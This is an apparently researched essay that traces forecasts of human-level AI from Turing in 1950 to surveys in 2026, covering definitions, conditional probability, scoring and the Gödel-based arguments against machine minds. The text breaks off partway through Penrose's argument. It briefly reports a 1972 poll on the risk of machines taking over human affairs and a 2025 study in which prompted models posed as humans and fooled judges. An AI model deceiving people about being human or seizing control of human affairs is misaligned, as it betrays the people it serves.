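# When, or whether: predictions of human-level AI from 1950 to 2026 and how they have fared

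## What a forecast of human-level AI says, and how "whether" differs from "when"

Human-level AI means a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. Researchers have predicted dates for its arrival since 1950, and during that time philosophers, mathematicians and some AI researchers have argued that no such machine will ever exist. Whether machines can reach human level at all is a separate question from when they will do so if they can, but most writing on the subject conflates the two. A person may feel sure about the first and have no idea about the second. Someone can also consistently think that human-level AI will probably never arrive but that, if it does, it will arrive soon.

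### What counts as human level

The oldest test still in use is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 along with a dated prediction. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) lists the usual complaints that the test relies on deception, depends on subjective verdicts and covers only language. The result also depends heavily on how hard the judges try. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says language models now routinely pass some forms of the test, but defends the idea because a hostile version with expert judges can probe almost any human ability.

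Surveys of AI researchers define human-level AI by the work machines can do. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), run by the research group AI Impacts, says high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is a qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". It asked other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers.

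Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, called the questions about HLMI and FAOL logically similar, yet respondents date FAOL decades later. The survey's wording concerns machines that "could be built", so it does not support explaining the gap by saying that FAOL requires machines to be already at work in every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, nonetheless describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

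An earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined HLMI less strictly, as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Most" and "typical" set a much lower bar than "every" and "better", so, as Grace and colleagues pointed out, the earlier surveys should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed test. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) tabulates rival definitions going back to 1997, when Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence. Another definition in the table is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025),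 by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Sarma and colleagues cite scores on that scale of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5.

The Forecasting Research Institute needed a definition of AGI that its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record on resolved forecasting questions) could vote on. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

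Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probabilities, replaced the general idea with checklists. The question it now titles *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) began life as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. One unified system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
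- score 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that take common sense to resolve;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, on less than 100 hours of play.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a higher bar for "general" AI. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to unmask the machine, assemble a scale-model Ferrari from written instructions, average 90% accuracy on a broad set of expert questions, and meet a programming criterion. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, objects that this list is both too strict and too lax. Because robotics lags, the model car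 could delay the date until long after AI does remote jobs. A system could also meet every criterion and still fail at most remote jobs, since none of the criteria tests long projects or original science.

Suppose a system did desk work better than every expert, and cheaply, but couldn't fix a leaking pipe under a kitchen sink because it had no way to hold a wrench. It would meet some of these definitions but not others.

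| Definition | Does the desk-only system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Imitation game | Yes. It only has to talk about pipes as a person would. |
| *A Definition of AGI* | It can. The tests are of cognition. |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | It can. Nothing on the list needs hands. |
| Metaculus, "general" | No. It cannot assemble the model car. |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | It can. Physical tasks do not count. |
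| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Arguable. It depends on what share of professions need hands. |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | No. The pipe is a task, and HLMI covers every task. |
| FAOL | No. Plumbing is an occupation. |

If the system also had hands, it could do everything a person can do. But if each repair cost twice what a plumber charges, it still would not meet the definition of HLMI or FAOL, because both require the machine to be cheaper than a human worker.

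### The curve, and the number that multiplies it

Once human-level AI is defined, a forecast is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that it will have arrived by then. The curve can only rise or stay level. The year in which it crosses 50% is the median, which people usually quote when they give a single date. In August 2025 the crowd on Metaculus put the median for "weakly general" AI at April 2027, with a 25% chance by January 2026 and a 75% chance by June 2030. It put the last 2.3% of the probability after 2200, when the question closes. That 2.3% combines the chance that the system will arrive after 2200 with the chance that it never will.

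Separating those beliefs takes one line of algebra. Let p be the probability that human-level AI ever arrives, and let F(t) be the probability that it has arrived by year t, given that it arrives at some point. Then

P(by year t) = p × F(t)

The dispute over "whether" is about p, and the dispute over "when" is about F. F describes a conditional forecast, one that holds only if something else is true.

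Suppose a forecaster has p = 0.9 and gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045 if it ever arrives. The unconditional chance of arrival by 2045 is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This is below one half, so the unconditional median year is later, when F reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. It is about a year later if F rises steeply after 2045, and decades later if F is nearly flat. A forecaster with p = 0.4 has no unconditional median year, because the chance of arrival never exceeds 0.4. If that forecaster gives 2045 as a median, it must be the median conditional on human-level AI arriving.

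A forecaster with very different beliefs can give the same 45%. Someone with p = 0.5 who is 90% sure that human-level AI, if it ever comes, will come by 2045 gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The first forecaster is almost sure that human-level AI will come but unsure when, while the second mainly doubts whether it will come at all. Their answers can't be distinguished in a poll whose only question is the chance of human-level AI by 2045.

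In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts separately whether AGI would arrive and when. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. Linear interpolation between the last two puts the unconditional median near 2057, seven years after the 2050 date a headline would give. These figures are rough because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly. The remaining 20% includes AGI arriving after 2100 and AGI that most of the panel does not recognise, as well as AGI never arriving.

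Survey methods can set p even if nobody has argued for that value. Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, fitted a gamma curve (a standard family of smooth rising curves) through them and averaged the results. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the fitted forecast gives "never" no probability, whatever the respondent believed. Half of the respondents had to name the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, which someone whose p is 0.85 cannot do. AI Impacts also told respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so even the plain HLMI date is a conditional forecast that leaves out wars and collapses.

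### Four things "possible" can mean

Anyone arguing about p needs to specify which kind of possibility they mean. In the weakest sense, human-level AI is possible in principle if nothing in logic or physics rules it out. It is feasible with known methods if somebody could build it without another discovery. AI Impacts used almost exactly this sense when it asked about 39 narrower tasks. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. Affordability is a separate condition, which the definitions of HLMI and FAOL include with the words "more cheaply". The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires that someone has actually built the machine.

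Some of these can hold without the others. A working machine proves that human-level AI is possible in principle and that a method exists, but running it may cost more than employing the workers it would replace. A cheap, known method may also go unused because a government bans it or nobody wants the result.

Human-level AI could exist for a while before it changes much. Sarma and colleagues separate a capability's existence from its deployment in ordinary products and from its measurable effects on society. They cite research on American factories, where electricity raised productivity only two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag may not be as long for AI. Their distinction still matters, because a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs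 until 2045 can both be right.

"Only a matter of time" can mean any of the four. Someone who says it because brains are physical objects and physical objects can be copied has given a reason to think human-level AI is possible in principle. That removes one reason to set p at zero, but setting p close to 1 also requires reason to think that people will find the method, be able to pay for it, and not be stopped or distracted. "Never" is just as ambiguous, since it may mean that machines cannot think or only that building human-level AI will always cost too much.

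Taken literally, the phrase means p = 1, but whether that is true depends on how the yearly chance changes over time. If human-level AI had a steady 1% chance of arriving each year, it would be more likely than not to arrive within 69 years and almost certain to arrive eventually. If that 1% instead halved every decade, as it might if the easy ideas ran out, the total chance over all future time would be only about 18%.

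### Why an open forecast has no score yet

*Forecasting* (2020) describes the standard way to grade forecasts, which is to wait until the outcome is known and then apply a scoring rule. The best-known rule, from Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. The forecaster who gave a probability of 0.45 that human-level AI would arrive by 2045 will score 0.30 if it does and 0.20 if it does not. A forecaster who gave 0.60 will score 0.16 if it does and 0.36 if it does not. Nobody can know which of them did better until human-level AI arrives or 2045 ends, and judging a forecaster's skill takes many such results.

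There is therefore little evidence on forecasts of this length. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers mostly study short-range questions because they do not want to wait fifty years for a result. Conditional forecasts also can't be scored when the condition fails. A prediction market has to refund the bets in that case, and similarly, nobody will be able to score F if human-level AI never comes.

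Until a forecast can be scored against the outcome, people can compare it with other forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024), an ongoing test of AI forecasters, provisionally scores forecasts on open prediction-market questions by their distance from the human crowd's estimate the day before, and gives a definitive score only when the question resolves. This is reasonable because crowd estimates move closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches. That justification is weak for a question that may stay open until 2200, and distance from the crowd then measures little more than disagreement with it.

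A forecaster's answers can be checked against each other however distant the dates they cover. A chance by 2060 cannot be lower than the same person's chance by 2045, and the unconditional curve has to equal p × F(t). A forecaster can be entirely consistent and still wrong, but *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that AI forecasters with more consistent conditional probabilities also tended to have better Brier scores, though it tested only a limited selection of forecasters. Human experts do poorly on this kind of check. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year that matched a given probability and others for the probability that matched a given year. Both questions should produce the same curve, but the answers produced different ones. At least one of those curves must misstate what the researchers believed, but the check cannot show which.

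Claims about whether human-level AI will arrive are even harder to check than claims about when. A forecast that it will arrive by 2045 can be proved wrong when 2045 ends, but a forecast that it will arrive some day can never be proved wrong. A forecast that it will never arrive could be proved wrong tomorrow, but no date will confirm it.

Somebody also has to decide whether the predicted event has happened, which can be difficult. Metaculus also ran *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, about the medal that its "weakly general" checklist uses as a standard, and closed the question as "Ambiguous". In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that AGI was here, by criteria its analysts had written down in August 2025. They complained that the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had helped to develop a definition of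 AGI, now argued from ten requirements in a bet, several of them closer to superintelligence. Someone who had predicted "AGI by 2027" without defining the term could already claim to be right by Forrester's criteria, but not yet by the terms of Marcus's bet.

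## The first predictions and the first poll, 1950 to 1973

Most of the dates that researchers named between 1950 and 1973 have passed, so we can now check their forecasts. Several founders of AI did promise human-level machines within about twenty years, as the usual story goes, and they were wrong. But some of the famous predictions were weaker than people remember, and the most extreme one may be a journalist's invention. In the first poll of the field, in 1972, most respondents put human-level AI more than twenty years away.

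### Turing's two forecasts

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), published in a philosophy journal, contains the first forecast with numbers. Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program a computer to play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. The machine would only have to fool three judges in ten, while a judge guessing at random would be wrong half the time. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

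Turing based his forecast on an estimate that the program would need about 10^9 binary digits of storage, some 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was using. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years could just about fill that storage if they discarded none of their work. As a shortcut, he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then educating it.

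Turing was roughly right about the hardware. He predicted computers with a storage capacity of a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which is about as much memory as a home computer had in 2000. But by then nobody had written a program that could play the imitation game as well as he predicted.

Turing, the mathematician Max Newman and colleagues discussed the test on BBC radio in January 1952 (*Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*). When Newman raised the case of "no questions barred", Turing said that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* goes too far in concluding from this remark that Turing never expected a machine to pass around 2000. He did forecast that in 1950, but for a much easier test, with an average judge, a five-minute limit and a machine that may fail most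 of the time.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which reported an experiment close to Turing's design. The judges were either undergraduates or people recruited online. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, over the real person in 73% of its games. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same instructions, in 56%. They chose GPT-4o, a baseline, in 21%, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

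In Turing's terms, judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27% of the time and LLaMa 44% of the time, both far below his ceiling of 70%. His forecast had come true by 2025 at the latest, about 25 years late. The machines were also much bigger than he expected. LLaMa's 405 billion parameters, at sixteen binary digits each, take up about 6,500 times the storage he estimated.

ELIZA's score shows that the 1950 forecast set a low bar. Judges picked it out 77% of the time, so a program from the 1960s missed Turing's mark by only seven points. The 1952 forecast is still open. Only a machine that holds up under unrestricted questioning before 2052 can prove it wrong, and five-minute chats with undergraduates do not test for that.

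### Dartmouth, and four predictions for 1967

In the early 1950s Turing was almost alone in arguing publicly that machines could think. Researchers in the United States soon joined him. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month, ten-man study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College for the following summer, and the term became the field's name.

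The proposal started from the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. This is a claim about whether human-level AI is possible. The proposal's claim about when covered only parts of the problem, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. According to the proposal, a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these in a single summer.

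Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call the Dartmouth predictions wildly inaccurate, but add that they would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. The objections that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later raised from outside the field proved more accurate, although by every reasonable measure the Dartmouth predictions deserved more trust.

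Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were more specific. In a talk that Simon gave in November 1957, which they published in 1958, they made four predictions for the next ten years:

- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
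- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what programs are like.

None of these is a forecast of human-level AI, but Simon came closer to one in a passage from the same talk, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the range of problems they could handle would match the range open to the human mind. He gave no date, but Muehlhauser takes him to have meant the next few decades, which seems fair given the ten-year predictions he made alongside it.

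By 1967 no computer was close to the chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The theorem prediction is harder to score. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but a person had posed it, so the program proved something important without discovering it. Simon and Newell did not say which critics would judge the music, or how many had to approve. Computer models became one part of psychology, but most psychological theories in 1967 had nothing to do with programs.

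### Dates for human-level AI itself

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more willing than anyone else to name a year. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not be built within a hundred years. If it was, he guessed it would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. His forecast is clearer than most later ones because he separated the question of whether such a machine would be built from the question of when.

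In 1962 he also guessed that an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine and science accelerates from there, would come in 1978. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. Over eleven years his central date had moved about fifteen years later, though the targets differ a little.

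Good reasoned that evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, with only the last million in human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. The argument assumes that whatever took evolution longest will also take engineers longest. Deep Blue is one counterexample, since it beat the best human chess player without anything like a lizard's abilities.

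People quote Simon more often than Good, usually for his prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". They tend to date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI, because the same passage says that people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and providing services that need face-to-face contact.

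The context weakens the quotation less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave him the typing, and people might likewise keep driving bulldozers that machines could drive. Simon began the quoted sentence with "Technologically" and the next one with "Economically". So he wrongly forecast that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, but he did not forecast that they would do it more cheaply or put people out of work.

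Minsky was vaguer in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The word "may" makes that prediction almost impossible to prove wrong. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was in the 1990s, and the prediction had not come true by then.

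Minsky denied making the most extreme forecast of the period. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him, "with quiet certitude", to expect a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this wishful and predicted fifteen years.

Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article came out and later said the quotation was made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article also gets easily checked details wrong. It misspells the name of the robot it is about, calls Turing "Ronald", and describes the robot as fit to roam the Moon for months when, according to one history of the field, it could barely get down a straight corridor.

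Minsky later said that he had agreed at the time with McCarthy's joke that, with really hard work, an intelligent system would arrive in four to four hundred years. That may be hindsight, since the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing the joke dates from 1981. But three years before the *Life* article, Minsky had said in print that the date was a generation away, so a prediction of three to eight years would have been a drastic change of mind. It seems safer not to attribute the quotation to him.

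### Why small successes looked like the beginning of large ones

These men had working programs. Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. To prove a statement in symbolic logic, it worked backwards, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that implied the statement. If it found none, it tried to prove a simpler statement that would lead to the original. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and one of its proofs was shorter than theirs.

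Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play checkers. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, judged that it played as well as a strong county player and far better than Samuel himself. This was an answer to the claim that a computer can only give back what its programmer has put in.

To get from there to human-level AI, the founders relied on two further beliefs. One was that games and proofs contain the essence of intelligence. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers said this explicitly and expected that whoever understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". The other was that their method was general. A program that searches through possibilities, guided by rules of thumb, needs only a list of permitted steps and a way to recognise a solution, and a great many problems have both. On that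 view, most of the remaining work was to find better rules and build bigger machines.

Search becomes expensive very quickly, however. If a program has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, it has to examine about b^d positions. A game of noughts and crosses can go at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways, and a machine that checked a thousand a second would get through them all in six minutes. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. The same machine would take this long to choose one of them:

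| Half-moves ahead | Positions to examine | Time at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | Three weeks |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 71 years |
| 10 | 2,800 trillion | 87,000 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could search only about two half-moves further. Following every line of play to the end of a game lasting eighty half-moves would require examining roughly 10^123 positions.

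The pioneers knew this. Newman said on the radio in 1952 that writing a routine to analyse chess completely would take an hour or two, if you didn't mind it running for billions of years. Turing replied that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this time factor.

A program can avoid this by examining fewer moves. If it considers only the seven most promising moves in each position, looking eight half-moves ahead means examining 5.8 million positions, which takes an hour and a half instead of 71 years. But somebody has to supply the rule that picks the seven. If the rule leaves out the best move, the program does not examine it, and the rule is useless for anything other than chess.

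Michie called this growth the "combinatorial explosion" and thought that almost the entire craft of AI lay in fighting it, mainly by giving programs knowledge. In one of his examples, a puzzle of McCarthy's, two opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Trial and error can't settle whether this is possible on a large board. It is impossible on a board of any size, because the two missing squares are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. A program could use that fact about colour if a person supplied it, but getting a program to come up with such facts for itself was an unsolved problem.

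DENDRAL, a program supplied with knowledge of chemistry, identified certain classes of organic compound better than post-doctoral chemists did, but that knowledge would not have helped it play checkers. For one ether, 11,428,365 molecular structures fitted the chemical formula. The program cut these to 22,366 by applying its theory of chemical stability to readings from a mass spectrometer, and one further kind of measurement left a single structure.

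Everyday problems are harder still, because nobody can write down the relevant knowledge in advance. Michie compared the Apollo guidance computer with a machine that could go down the road to the tobacconist and back. The Apollo computer took astronauts to the Moon and back through a world that a few equations could describe, and programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. The machine on the errand would have to deal with blocked stairs, a locked front door and the weather. Michie thought people underestimate how hard such errands are because everyone is a grandmaster at them and has forgotten learning how.

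Deep Blue eventually fulfilled Simon and Newell's prediction by winning at chess. It relied on knowledge that specialists had tuned by hand and hardware that examined on the order of a hundred million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. The founders had cared about chess because they thought it would reveal how intelligence works in general, but Deep Blue's victory suggested that it did not.

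### What sixty-seven computer scientists expected in 1972

All the forecasters so far chose to publish a date, but most of their colleagues never did. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might come, and he suspects that people who doubted it would be soon had less reason to write.

Some researchers were more cautious. Shannon, one of the four who proposed the Dartmouth study, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a job that was easy to describe. He warned that such a machine might be very difficult to invent. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected it to be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. That left about fifteen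 years for people and computers to work as partners, though Licklider allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

People could answer the 1972 poll whether or not they had a date to announce. Michie, who worked in the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, calls it by far the earliest expert survey on the subject. How the 67 were chosen is unknown, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself.

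Respondents estimated the number of years before there would be a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie printed the results only as a chart, but Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, put them in a table, from which Muehlhauser takes these shares (they add up to 101% because of rounding):

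| Years until human level | Share | People, roughly | When the answer expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% | 18 | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 | 32% | 21 | 2022 |
| More than 50 | 42% | 28 | Still open |

Accounts differ on what the middle group said. Muehlhauser treats the answers as ranges, while AI Impacts describes them as "20", "50" and "more than 50", as though each person had picked from a list. If AI Impacts is right, about three quarters of the respondents expected to wait fifty years or more. If Muehlhauser is right, three quarters expected to wait more than twenty years, and 42% definitely expected to wait fifty or more. Either way, the typical respondent was far more cautious than Simon had been in 1960, although about a quarter expected a wait as short as he had.

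As of January 2015, almost three quarters of these predictions had not yet been proved wrong (Grace 2015, *Michie and overoptimism*). The middle group's date has since passed too, which leaves only the 42% who answered "more than 50". That answer has no upper limit, so the group may include both people who expected human-level AI in 2030 and people who thought it would never come. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

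The poll also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of respondents called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most still thought that achieving the field's goals would enhance human intellectual and cultural life. Michie expected complete but very primitive working models before long, but declined to guess how much longer they would take to reach near-human performance.

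The poll shows that early AI researchers were not all optimists, at least by 1972, but it can't show what the field believed in 1958. The respondents had had sixteen years since Dartmouth to watch programs work on small problems and fail on larger ones, and Muehlhauser infers from several histories that most researchers had lost their early confidence by the early to middle 1970s. Some of the 42% may well have agreed with Simon when he gave his talk.

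### The forecasts against their due dates

| Who | When | What they predicted | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | After five minutes, an average judge identifies the machine no more than 70% of the time | About 2000 | Late; true by 2025 |
| Turing | 1950 | Educated people speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | 2000 | No agreed test |
| Turing | 1952 | No machine stands a chance with "no questions barred" for at least 100 years | 2052 | Open |
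| McCarthy, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon | 1955 | A significant advance on one or more problems of machine intelligence in a summer | 1956 | Missed, in Armstrong and colleagues' judgement |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Late; Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; EQP proved a conjecture posed by a person in 1996 |
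| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychological theories take the form of programs | 1967 | Missed |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within a century | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime | None fixed; Minsky died in 2016 | Too hedged to score |
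| Good | 1962 | An intelligence explosion | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved | 1990s | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life* | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Did not happen; Minsky denied saying it |
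| 27% of the 1972 poll | 1972 | Adult human level in 20 years or fewer | 1992 | Missed |
| 32% of the 1972 poll | 1972 | Adult human level in 20 to 50 years | 2022 | Missed |
| 42% of the 1972 poll | 1972 | Adult human level in more than 50 years | After 2022 | Open |

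## Arguments that machines could not do it, and the setbacks of 1961 to 1994

By the time of the 1972 poll, two philosophers, John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus, had already argued in print for something close to "never". The philosopher John Searle followed in 1980, and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 and 1994. The four denied different things, though people often remember them all as having said that AI is impossible. Lucas and Penrose denied that a computer could match human mathematical insight. Dreyfus denied that a digital program could cope with everyday life. Searle allowed that a program might do everything a person does and denied only that it would understand any of it.

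### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system consists of starting assumptions and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The rules are so exact that a clerk could apply them without knowing what the statements mean. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that, in any such system that includes adding and multiplying whole numbers, one can write a statement, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial, it cannot prove G. Since that is what G means, G is true.

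Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine follows fixed rules from fixed starting information, so the truths of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that it cannot prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
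4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.

An engineer could add G to the machine's starting assumptions, but that would make a different machine with a new G. Programming the machine to keep adding such statements forever doesn't help either, because the rule that generates them is finite, so the enlarged system still has a G. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names any machine, and Lucas then has to find one thing it can't do. That thing can be trivial, because he is arguing that minds and machines differ, not that minds are better.

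The third step is the weak one. Gödel showed that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system, but if the system describes the person's own mind, he must know that his mind is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people are machines, the same limit applies to them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply.

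Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, whereas people withdraw one of their claims when they notice a conflict. Withdrawing a claim shows that people try to be consistent, but not that they succeed. Lucas himself gave the example of naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense and turned out to contain a contradiction.

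The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects many other replies. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that the formal system for a human mind might be so complicated that no human could work out its G. Whiteley (1962), in a reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*, compared the argument to a conjuring trick and offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it. So people also face sentences they cannot consistently assert, and this limit does not show that Lucas lacks a mind.

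Even if Lucas's argument works, it has little effect on the probability that human-level AI will arrive. Lucas accepted that machines could reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and that somebody might one day build a system complicated enough to get the Gödel question right. He would then say that the builder had created a mind and that the system was no longer a machine, whatever it looked like. That label would not change what the system could do. Armstrong and colleagues note that the argument sets no limit on what intelligent machines can do, and that it treats a real program as more like a perfect logician than a fallible person.

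### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The new version does not require anyone to write down the formal system for a human mind. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, which follows one by the philosopher David Chalmers, it runs like this:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
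2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that statement.
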